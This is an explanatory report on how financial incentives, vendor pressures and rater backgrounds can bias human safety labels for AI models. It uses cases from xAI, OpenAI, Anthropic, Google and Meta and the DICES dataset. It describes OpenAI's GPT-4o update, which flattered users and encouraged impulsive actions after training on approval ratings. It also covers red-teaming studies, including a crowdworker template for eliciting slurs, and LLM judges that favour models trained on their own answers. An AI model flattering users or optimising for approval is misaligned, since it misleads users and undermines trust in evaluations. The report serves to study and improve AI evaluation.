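On September 12, 2025, xAI emailed its generalist tutors to announce layoffs. It dismissed at least 500 people (Reuters, *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators*, 2025), about a third of a team of 1,500 (Entrepreneur, *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, 2025). They lost access to company systems the same day, though xAI said it would pay them until their contracts ended or until November 30. The company described the layoffs as a change of strategy and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including medicine, finance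 and safety.

Tutors with so little job security may hesitate to keep telling a manager that the instructions are wrong. But someone who expects to leave in six months has less to gain from pleasing the company than someone hoping for a long career there. In-house labelers can also have very different financial interests depending on their job. xAI's advertisement for a *Safety Tutor*, who applies safety policies when labelling, lists medical benefits and hourly pay as perks. Its advertisement for a *Senior Analyst* in safety operations offers $43.75 to $62.50 an hour plus equity.

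### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and described its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some of its own testers had sensed a problem before the launch.

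At the time, OpenAI checked an update with automated tests of abilities such as math and coding, and with safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of ordinary users and compared the two versions by their ratings and how people used them. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". These testers had "internalized" the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. OpenAI thus treated a shared belief in the company's aims as a qualification for the job.

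Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of the testers' impressions alone, and chose to launch.

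The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI believes this reward helped make the model too agreeable. A model trained to win approval was likely to do well on the test, much as Llama Guard did well on labels from the team that had labelled its training data.

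The testers' employment does not seem to have distorted their judgment, since some of them raised doubts about their own employer's product. If there was a conflict of interest, it affected the people who weighed those doubts against signs that users liked the update, because a popular product is good for the company. A more innocent explanation is that managers often trust numbers from many users over a vague impression from a few colleagues, and OpenAI does not mention revenue or a deadline. Testers may also have felt that earlier updates were slightly off when nothing was wrong. It is hard to judge how unreasonable the decision was at the time without knowing how often that happened.

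OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI still decides which impressions are serious enough to stop a launch.

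The testers' doubts were recorded because they could describe them in their own words. If they had instead been marking responses safe or unsafe under a policy with no category for sycophancy, they would probably have marked a flattering response safe, and the labels might not have included their warning at all.

### Shares and exit agreements

Employees at the leading developers now have far more money at stake than they did in 2025. Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, though some surely hold far more than others.

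Anthropic employees cannot sell all their shares at once. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that current and former employees and some other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Restrictions on further shares end in stages, starting with about 303 million on December 15 and the same number on January 5. An employee who labels a test set in early December may therefore be able to sell shares within days.

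OpenAI is still private, but in August 2026 it bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to Zhao Ying in *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份*, which cites Bloomberg. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Until then, it reportedly wants employees to focus on short-term revenue (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). The value of any xAI equity presumably now depends on SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which has bought xAI.

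Even so, a labeler with $44 million in shares gains almost nothing from marking one response safe, because one label will not move the share price. The incentive is much stronger for someone with the discretion Thompson worries about, such as the power to approve a launch.

Shares can also discourage employees from criticizing their company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left, refused to sign and said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees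 it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it.

These agreements could have stopped the public from learning about bad labels, because former employees are among the few people who know how a company produced its scores and no longer need its approval. The agreements applied to people who were leaving, so they are not evidence that anyone changed a label.

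### What California's whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of the most powerful models from using contracts or policies to prevent employees from making protected reports about dangers, and from retaliating against those who do. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates.

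These protections don't cover most safety labelling. The law applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who found that colleagues had marked dangerous biological weapons advice as safe might well qualify, but a tutor who objected to lenient labels on racist jokes almost certainly would not, nor would a vendor's employee. The law also doesn't protect someone who reports their concerns to a newspaper.

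A lawsuit against xAI involves alleged retaliation of the kind such laws aim to prevent. Devin Kim, a former engineer, says he complained repeatedly that the company was failing to prioritize safety while developing Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leaders about safety. These are one side's allegations, and the dismissal came before SB 53 took effect.

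### Which way do staff lean?

Employees may favor the label "safe" because it makes their company look better, but safety staff also have reasons to favor "unsafe". Their job is to find problems, so a test that finds none can look like wasted effort. Many chose the work because AI worries them, and xAI has advertised for safety tutors with a "deep commitment to addressing existential risks". They may also believe that a public failure would harm the company more than a delayed launch.

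A simple calculation shows how the same job can push people in either direction. Suppose a labeler thinks there is a probability p that a response breaks the policy. Missing a real violation would cost the labeler M, in blame or guilt, and a false alarm would cost F, perhaps in arguments with the product team. Marking the response unsafe is the less costly choice when

p > F / (F + M)

A labeler who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm will flag any response with more than a 10 percent chance of breaking the policy, while one who thinks the reverse will flag only those with more than a 90 percent chance. The two could agree that a response has a 40 percent chance of breaking the policy and still label it differently.

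Some employees have urged caution. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety teams at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o. These people turned out to be right, so their warnings show good judgment rather than a bias toward labeling responses unsafe. Such a bias would produce false alarms, but the news rarely covers those or employees who quietly mark too many responses safe.

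The evidence for a bias toward "safe" labels is also indirect. Kim's allegations and OpenAI's exit agreements suggest that employees can suffer for speaking up, and the value of their shares gives them a motive to favour "safe" labels, but none of this shows that anyone assigned a wrong label. Experiments have found that people's judgments shift toward the side that employs them, but those experiments did not test AI safety labelling.

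It also isn't always clear which label would serve the company. After Grok's sexualized images spread, California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission all opened investigations. Yet between January 1 and 19, 2026, average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 percent higher than in the same period of December. An employee thinking about legal risk would have had reason to flag those images, while one thinking about growth might have let them through.

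The direction of any bias may therefore depend on the employee's role. A developer could check this by comparing its safety staff's labels with outsiders' labels, then doing the same for its product staff.

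## Crowdworkers and vendor staff: how developers shape labels made by people they do not employ

Developers buy much of their labelling from people they do not employ. These labellers avoid some of the pressures that staff at companies like xAI and OpenAI face, but the developer usually still writes the labelling policy and chooses the examples, as IBM did with DataForce. The developer also sets the deadlines and often decides which labellers get more work. Each of these choices can move the labels toward the developer's view.

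Two 2022 studies by Anthropic and OpenAI show how developers shape the labels that outside workers produce. The models in them are long obsolete, but the studies include more about the labelers than developers usually publish today.

### Crowdworkers who rated their own attacks

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to make Anthropic's models say harmful things. They made 38,961 attempts. Meta later took its prompts for Llama Guard from this collection.

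Each worker wrote a short plan and then chatted with a model, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the model gave two responses and the worker picked the more harmful one. After the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' own sense of it.

Some of the models had safety training and others had none. Anthropic assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had, so a worker who wanted to make the company's safety training look good would have had to guess which models had received it.

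Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's platform for small paid tasks, where Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Workers didn't earn more by claiming success, but they could earn more by working faster. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term beginning with a given letter, changing only the letter and the group being insulted. Ganguli and colleagues attribute such low-quality attacks to the incentive to work quickly. About 50 people made roughly 80 percent of the attacks, so the habits of a few could affect the whole dataset. The pay clearly influenced which prompts Anthropic collected, though this doesn't show that it influenced the ratings.

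To see whether other people would agree with the attackers, Anthropic had three reviewers each rate a random sample of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters that averages agreement over every pair. It was only 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers together. Fleiss's kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as just as serious a disagreement as ratings of 0 and 4, so the team also reduced the scale to yes or no, counting 3 and 4 as success. Kappa then rose to 0.49, and to 0.55 without the attacker's rating.

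One could read that last rise as a sign that attackers exaggerated their success. A rough calculation shows how large the gap was. Four raters make six pairs: three pairs of reviewers, and three that match the attacker with a reviewer. If chance agreement was about the same for all six, the overall kappa is the average of the value for reviewer pairs and the value for attacker-reviewer pairs, x:

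0.49 ≈ (0.55 + x) / 2, so x ≈ 0.43

An attacker and a reviewer therefore agreed somewhat less than two reviewers did. The attackers had some stake in the result, since someone who has just spent several minutes trying to break a model may want to believe the attempt worked and may hope that good results will bring more tasks.

But there are other explanations. The attacker knew what the attack was meant to achieve and had seen the rejected response at every turn. The attackers came from a pool of some 300 strangers, who had different backgrounds and their own ideas of harm. The reviewers were a small group from Upwork, a freelancing platform. Anthropic paid them by the hour and gave them a shared Slack channel, where they could discuss examples with each other and the company's research staff.

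Discussion can greatly increase agreement. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other 65 to 80 percent of the time, depending on difficulty, and about 95 percent of the time after discussing the comparisons.

If attackers exaggerated, their average rating should be higher than the reviewers' average for the same transcripts. Kappa can't show this difference because it ignores the direction of a disagreement. The documentation for Anthropic's public dataset lists the attackers' ratings but not the reviewers' ratings of success. An outside team could rate the public transcripts again. For now, the reviewers' shared discussions explain the rise at least as well as the attackers' stake does. If that explanation is right, the more consistent labels came from the people in closest contact with the developer.

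The study's main finding has a different weakness. Ganguli and colleagues report that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. This trend appeared in a "harmlessness score" from a separate model, which Anthropic had trained on the crowdworkers' choices between pairs of responses, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic had also trained the models under attack to score well on this kind of model. Like Llama Guard on Meta's test set, they did well on a measure built from labels that had shaped their own training. Ganguli and colleagues report both results and acknowledge that the good scores are partly by design, but Anthropic chose which measure to put in the summary.

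### Hiring labelers who agree with the researchers

OpenAI was more selective about its labelers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, after a screening process with four parts:

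- Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or violent passages, and the researchers checked how often the flags matched their own.
- Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

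The researchers made the final choice subjectively, using soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on flagging and ranking, and a grade of 6 for writing.

OpenAI had a good reason to screen candidates, because labelers in its earliest work on summaries had approved of text that the researchers considered poor. But an agreement test can't distinguish a careless candidate from a careful one who disagrees.

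Suppose the test has 100 responses, 60 of them clear and 40 borderline, and the researchers mark most of the borderline ones safe. Every candidate gets the clear ones right. A lenient candidate matches the researchers on 32 borderline responses and scores 92 percent. A strict candidate matches them on 12 and scores 72 percent, which is below the cutoff. If OpenAI hires only the lenient candidates, they will mostly mark borderline responses safe and agree with one another. Their agreement would look like independent support for the researchers' view, although the researchers had selected for it. Strict researchers would end up with strict labelers in the same way.

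The published agreement figures are easy to misread because they compare different people:

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| Reddit summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Screened labelers with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Held-out labelers with each other | 77.3% |

The held-out labelers came from the same vendors but produced no training data, and OpenAI did not screen them. They agreed with each other more often than the screened labelers did, so the figures don't suggest that screening made the group more alike. This is only weak evidence against the worry about selection, because labelers can agree with each other without agreeing with the researchers.

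The summary project offers better evidence of the researchers' influence. Labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. OpenAI had trained the labelers on examples with the researchers' answers, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and dismissed the weakest performers. But leaving out labels from people who agreed with the researchers less often did not improve the model trained on the rest, so disagreement may have been a poor sign of bad work.

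The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data also carried out its main evaluation, much as Meta's red team labelled both the training and evaluation sets for Llama Guard. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, but OpenAI had trained the model on their preferences. As a sensible check, held-out labelers who had produced no training data also compared the models. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people. But the check doesn't measure how much OpenAI's instructions contributed, because the held-out group presumably followed the same ones.

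OpenAI's instructions to labelers made a large difference. They put helpfulness first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. If a user asked for help with a scam and the response provided it in full, a contractor might rank that response near the top for training and near the bottom in the evaluation, even if their own view of scams stayed the same.

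OpenAI also changed the questions it asked labelers, who at first marked whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether a response contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. Most of these problems were too rare in responses to the customers' prompts to show a significant difference between models.

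Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge their influence on the labels, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences" because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also list being paid among the influences on the contractors' preferences. This arrangement may suit training data, but labelers chosen and guided this way act more as the researchers' assistants than as an independent check on them.

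### Google's raters and the clock

Google relies on vendors for much of its rating work. One vendor, Hitachi's subsidiary GlobalLogic, employs some raters directly and others through at least seven subcontractors. Many of these workers describe their jobs in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union-CWA (AWU-CWA), which organizes raters, and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited people through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers are probably overrepresented. The union also has an interest in the findings because it is campaigning for better pay at GlobalLogic.

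Many of the survey's findings are labor grievances. The median wage was $15 an hour, only 23 percent of workers had health insurance from their employer, and most were not paid while waiting for tasks. These problems matter in themselves, but a badly paid person can still label accurately. To show that working conditions changed the labels, researchers would have to compare labels made under different conditions, or at least show that the conditions changed how people did the task. The survey has no such comparison, but some workers described doing the task differently.

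Among the 69 percent of workers whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half said the estimate was often too short for them to do the task accurately. A rater at Telus, another of Google's vendors, described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long. Any extra time was unpaid. At $14 an hour, a rater who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task earns $7 an hour for it.

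Time limits can bias labels toward "safe" even if the rater feels no loyalty to Google, because someone who watches only the first few minutes of a video will miss any violation that comes later and mark the video acceptable. They can also leave gaps in an evaluation set, as a rule to skip sensitive material would. More than 60 percent of the workers with time limits said they at least occasionally skipped or escalated a task because the time was too short.

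Competition between vendors adds to the pressure. A worker at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, recalled the head of the Google rating projects telling staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", because they had not yet won the next project. In this account, the vendor's wish to please Google led to demands for speed, but nobody told the raters to rate Google's models leniently.

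Google also used to encourage raters to skip responses that required expertise they lacked, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This almost certainly changed some labels. A response about a heart drug that would once have gone to someone with medical knowledge could now be rated by someone who can judge only whether it is clear and polite. AWU-CWA and TechEquity warn that the change could make Google's Gemini models less accurate, but they offer no measurements, and it isn't obvious that such ratings would favor Gemini.

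Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic had fired workers who were improving Gemini and Google's AI search features after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. If the reports are accurate, the remaining raters may be less willing to object to a bad guideline. However, Silva does not suggest that GlobalLogic fired anyone for the labels they assigned.

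Pay can also push labelers toward "unsafe" labels. A former worker on Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, described tasks that gave workers two hours to attack a model and paid them only if it "broke" in that time. A worker who is running out of time therefore has a financial incentive to count a doubtful response as a success. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 did not have this incentive because they earned the same whether or not their attacks worked.

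This is only one person's account, but it describes a more direct conflict of interest than share ownership creates, because the worker's pay for two hours depended on a single label. The conflict also works against the developer, because it would make the model look less safe than it is.

### Labelers who ask a chatbot

Andrew Lauzon, a union member and senior rater at GlobalLogic, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini instead of doing their own research, so they could finish in five minutes and move on. If a rater checks a Gemini response by asking Gemini, a factual error may pass as correct. The rating would then favor Google's model, although neither the rater nor the manager meant it to.

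Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found something similar in Brazil. Workers for the vendor Appen classified posts and advertisements for Meta, some of them about politics or the country's devastating floods. They earned about $0.10 per post and had to finish 40 an hour, or one every 90 seconds. In many cases they were not paid at all. Under this pressure, and without adequate guidelines, they often turned to ChatGPT for help, so Meta sometimes received output from a competitor's model instead of the human judgment it was paying for.

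This is better evidence than low pay that labels changed, because it concerns how people made the judgments. But it doesn't show how many labels came from ChatGPT or how many were wrong. The workers were also judging material on Meta's platforms, not responses from its AI models. Their conflict of interest was between accuracy and their hourly earnings, and they had no evident reason to care whether Meta looked good. Appen and Meta declined to answer Dias's questions about the training, pay and purpose of the projects.

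### Project Lily

OpenAI still relies on contractors. In September 2026, Cox reported from leaked documents that the company was hiring hundreds of them to read real ChatGPT conversations (*Inside 'Project Lily'*). A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible responses. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before its GPT-4o update, so having people look for it is an improvement.

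Most of the criticism in Cox's article concerns privacy. Users may not expect a stranger to read their conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that its filter for personal information can miss some details. This complaint is serious but unrelated to whether the ratings are accurate.

The instruction guides are more relevant. One says that an excellent response should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". A contractor who thinks a chatbot should not be warm at all has to set that view aside or break the rules, so the ratings partly reflect OpenAI's idea of a good conversation. As with xAI's instructions to its tutors, this would matter most if OpenAI published the ratings as evidence that it serves users well.

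The guides also tell contractors to escalate conversations with potential safety concerns. This makes sense when a user may be in danger, but it means that someone other than the contractor makes some of the hardest judgments.

### Vendors with a few large customers

Silva's study, which the Dutch research organization SOMO published in March 2026, identifies at least 30 vendors used by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18, while Google and Microsoft use 15 each. Some vendors get between 14 and 48 percent of their revenue from a single customer. They may not survive losing that customer, which can usually switch to another vendor.

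In 2024, Google ended a contract that had brought in about 30 percent of Appen's revenue. Appen then cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 jobs. A year earlier, US workers on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it was making its operations more efficient and moving the work to new suppliers. The timing doesn't prove that the raise was the reason, though it looks suspicious.

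A vendor in this position might hesitate to deliver labels that embarrass its largest customer. However, favorable labels help a developer mainly when they are used for a published score, and a developer that buys labels for training would have good reason to drop a vendor that hid the model's failures. Silva studied working conditions using media reports, union statements and company publications, and did not examine any labels. The study shows that developers have power over vendors, but not that any vendor has changed its labels to please a developer.

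Dias found that vendors often advertise projects under nicknames without naming the customer, and make workers sign agreements not to discuss them. This secrecy can accidentally reduce bias, because a labeler who doesn't know which company wants the labels can't favor it. But it also keeps readers of a safety score from finding out who made the labels and under what conditions. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta all refused to disclose which labeling services they had used.

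In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 percent of Scale AI, which had supplied some of InstructGPT's labelers three years earlier. Google soon cut its ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy and data. Google had provided about $150 million, or roughly 20 percent, of Scale's revenue. Other customers left too, and a month later Scale announced cuts of 200 employees and 500 contractors.

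Google's reported motive was confidentiality, not distrust of Scale's labels. The job losses are a labor grievance, and nothing in Silva's account suggests that Scale's labelers began to rate Meta's models more favorably. But because of the purchase, Meta now shares in Scale's largest gains and losses, including when Scale labels Meta's models. Calling such an evaluation "second-party" would be technically correct, but it would make Scale sound more distant from Meta than it is. At least nine other data-work companies also have investment from one or more of the five technology companies in the study.

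Scale told SOMO that it "remains an independent company" and that there was no evidence linking Meta's investment to its workers' earnings or opportunities. This reply addressed the complaint about labor, but not whether the investment could affect judgments about Meta's models.

### Firms that rank their customers' models

Some vendors also publish rankings of AI models. Scale AI's own experts judge models on private questions for its SEAL leaderboard. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, notes that Scale's customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it also ranks. A firm that sells training data to a developer has a reason to design tests that the developer's models do well on. The post presents no evidence that Scale has done so.

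There is a case for private rankings. Developers train models on internet text, which may include the questions and answers from public tests. If an evaluator keeps its questions secret, a developer can't easily train on them. The evaluator can also choose qualified judges, whereas a public voting site has little control over who votes. A firm with many competing customers may have reason to be fair, because favoring one would annoy the others. That protection is weaker if one developer owns almost half the firm and several of that developer's rivals are no longer customers.

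The post argues that a ranking could be biased even if everyone acted in good faith, because a vendor's experts might prefer models that had learned from the same experts' work. It tests this with a simulation in which two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, play the experts at two rival vendors. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained Model A on GPT-4o's answers and Model B on Claude's, and asked both experts to compare the two models' responses to 805 new prompts:

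| Judge | Preferred Model A | Preferred Model B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 |
| Claude | 314 | 489 |

Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 61 percent of the time, while GPT-4o was almost evenly split. The post reports a "self-bias" of 12.9 percent for GPT-4o and 10.5 percent for Claude, but both figures come from the same gap, divided by different totals. GPT-4o chose Model A 93 more times than Claude did, so Claude chose Model B 93 more times than GPT-4o did.

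The gap shows that the choice of judge matters, but not which judge was biased. If the two models were equally good, Claude favored its own student. If Model B was better 61 percent of the time, Claude was accurate and GPT-4o overrated Model A. A third judge that had trained neither model could help determine which explanation is right.

The simulation also involved no money and no human experts. It supports the idea that shared training and evaluation labels give a model an advantage, as they may have done for Llama Guard, but it can't show whether evaluators treat paying customers better. The post suggests that evaluators disclose their financial ties to developers, which would at least show readers where to look for possible bias. Outsiders could then compare SEAL's rankings of Meta's models before and after June 2025 with rankings by evaluators that have no ties to Meta.

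## Raters' backgrounds and affected communities: DICES and the removed Arabic Facebook posts

A labeler with no stake in a company's success can still miss a harm that someone else would notice at once. If all the labelers come from one company or region, they will probably miss the same harms.

Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 people who work on detecting harmful content or building language tools for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. One Tamil researcher said that "shuttlecock" is also an insult for Muslim women who wear the burka. The researcher's team included survivors of harassment, who recognized comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as part of a wider pattern of abuse. The researcher said that the gig workers companies hire are usually men and would mark the same comment harmless.

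Outsiders can also see harm where there is none. A Meta employee said that AI models learn from Western news articles to associate the phrase "Allahu Akbar" with terrorism, and that these teams have nobody to point out that people use it to express everyday joy and sorrow.

These are anecdotes about social media, and they can't show how often such mistakes happen. The interviewees also have a professional interest in more funding for local work.

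A company's finances can also determine who does the labeling. One interviewee recalled a social media company that had two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring. Another said their company had given Kenyan moderators texts in Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Interviewees said companies have always underfunded labeling for languages spoken in less profitable regions. The moderators may have had no reason to favor their companies, but the companies' efforts to save money limited what they could notice.

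### Google's DICES dataset

Most safety datasets have only three to five labels per conversation, too few to compare groups of people. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected at least 60. The team, mostly Google researchers, started with about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into giving an undesirable or unsafe response. They chose 1,340 of these, none longer than five turns, and asked raters to judge the chatbot's last response. The dataset has two parts:

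| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

DICES-350 is better for comparing groups because every rater judged every conversation. The researchers removed 19 raters who seemed careless, for example by answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 104 raters, 57 were women and 47 were men. Twenty-five were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half belonged to Generation Z.

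According to Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, the researchers also looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, and inspected each case by hand before removing anyone. This check could exclude the people a study of diversity needs, much as OpenAI's screening test could reject careful candidates who disagreed with its researchers. There is little sign that it did, since the researchers removed about a fifth of the raters in each ethnic group except Latino raters, all of whom they kept. Fourteen of the 19 raters they removed were men.

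The 16 questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and policy violations such as promoting a brand or celebrity. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a single "yes" made a rater's overall rating of the response "unsafe". If a rater thought a response endorsed a product, the rating was therefore "unsafe" even if the rater found nothing hateful or dangerous in it. Even so, just over 60 percent of the ratings were "safe" and 33 percent were "unsafe".

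Google's in-house trust and safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations. Thompson worries about discretion, and these experts have more of it than ordinary labellers because they write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five verified the label.

The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34 percent of the conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30 percent, and the reverse was true in 4 percent. If the experts marked half the conversations unsafe, which is roughly what the sampling aimed for, the crowd marked 24 percent unsafe and kappa between them was about 0.32.

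Google's employees were much stricter about a Google chatbot than outside raters were. The employees may have recognized policy violations that the outside raters missed, or flagged too much because finding problems is their job. They also had little to gain from leniency, since the paper reports no safety score for the chatbot. The result counts against the assumption that in-house labelers always lean toward "safe", but it doesn't show how the same experts would label a test whose score Google planned to publish.

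The crowd's majority label can also hide a large minority. If the experts and 45 of the 104 raters flagged a response, but the rest of the raters called it safe, the crowd's label was "safe".

### How much the groups differed

In one conversation, a user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 marked this unsafe, 35 marked it safe and the rest were unsure. Seventy percent of Black raters found it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of white raters, so a panel of only these white raters would not have had a majority for "unsafe". Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject of lynching.

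The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so it can't show how common such gaps are. To look for consistent patterns, they fitted a statistical model to about 101,000 ratings from both parts of DICES, by 252 raters. In simplified form, the model is:

rating = average + effect of the rater's groups + the rater's own strictness + how unsafe the conversation seems + random error

Without a term for each rater's own strictness, a few unusually strict people could make their whole group look strict.

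Race or ethnicity alone made no clear difference to the ratings once the model accounted for gender, age and education, but some combinations of race and gender did. The model estimated that East Asian women were about 54 percent less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to do so. A company that treated "Asian women" as one group could average out these opposite tendencies and conclude that there was no difference.

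Raters also responded differently to severity. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20 percent for conversations that experts considered benign to 53 percent for those they considered extreme. For white raters, it rose by only 11 percentage points.

However, only ten of the raters were Indigenous. Homan and colleagues also report that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were 3.12 times as likely as white raters to report unsafe content, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so they could plausibly be slightly less likely to do so.

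The result for age is even harder to use. Homan and colleagues call age a strong predictor but contradict themselves about its direction, writing in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe". A similar study of AI-generated images, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), found no sizeable difference between age groups as a whole.

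Combining race with other characteristics also did little to improve the fit of the model, which explained about 60 percent of the variation in ratings either way. These combinations help describe who disagreed, but are much less useful for predicting how a particular person will label a response.

### Inferring a rater's rules

Homan and colleagues looked at who the raters were, not at what they objected to. Oesterling and colleagues, whose examples of disagreement in DICES appeared earlier, wanted to know which features of a conversation led each rater to call it unsafe. Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. The team instead built Annotator Policy Models, which infer a rater's unwritten rules from the labels alone. For DICES, the method works as follows:

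1. A language model helps compile a list of features that could matter for safety, such as "false factual claims presented as true" or "model: changing the subject".
2. A language model records which features each conversation contains. It notes that a weapon is mentioned, for example, but not whether the mention is harmful.
3. An algorithm searches for a short set of rules that reproduces one rater's labels. Each rule combines one or more features. A conversation counts as unsafe if any rule applies to it, and otherwise as safe.
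4. The researchers compare two sets of rules and look for those that appear in only one.

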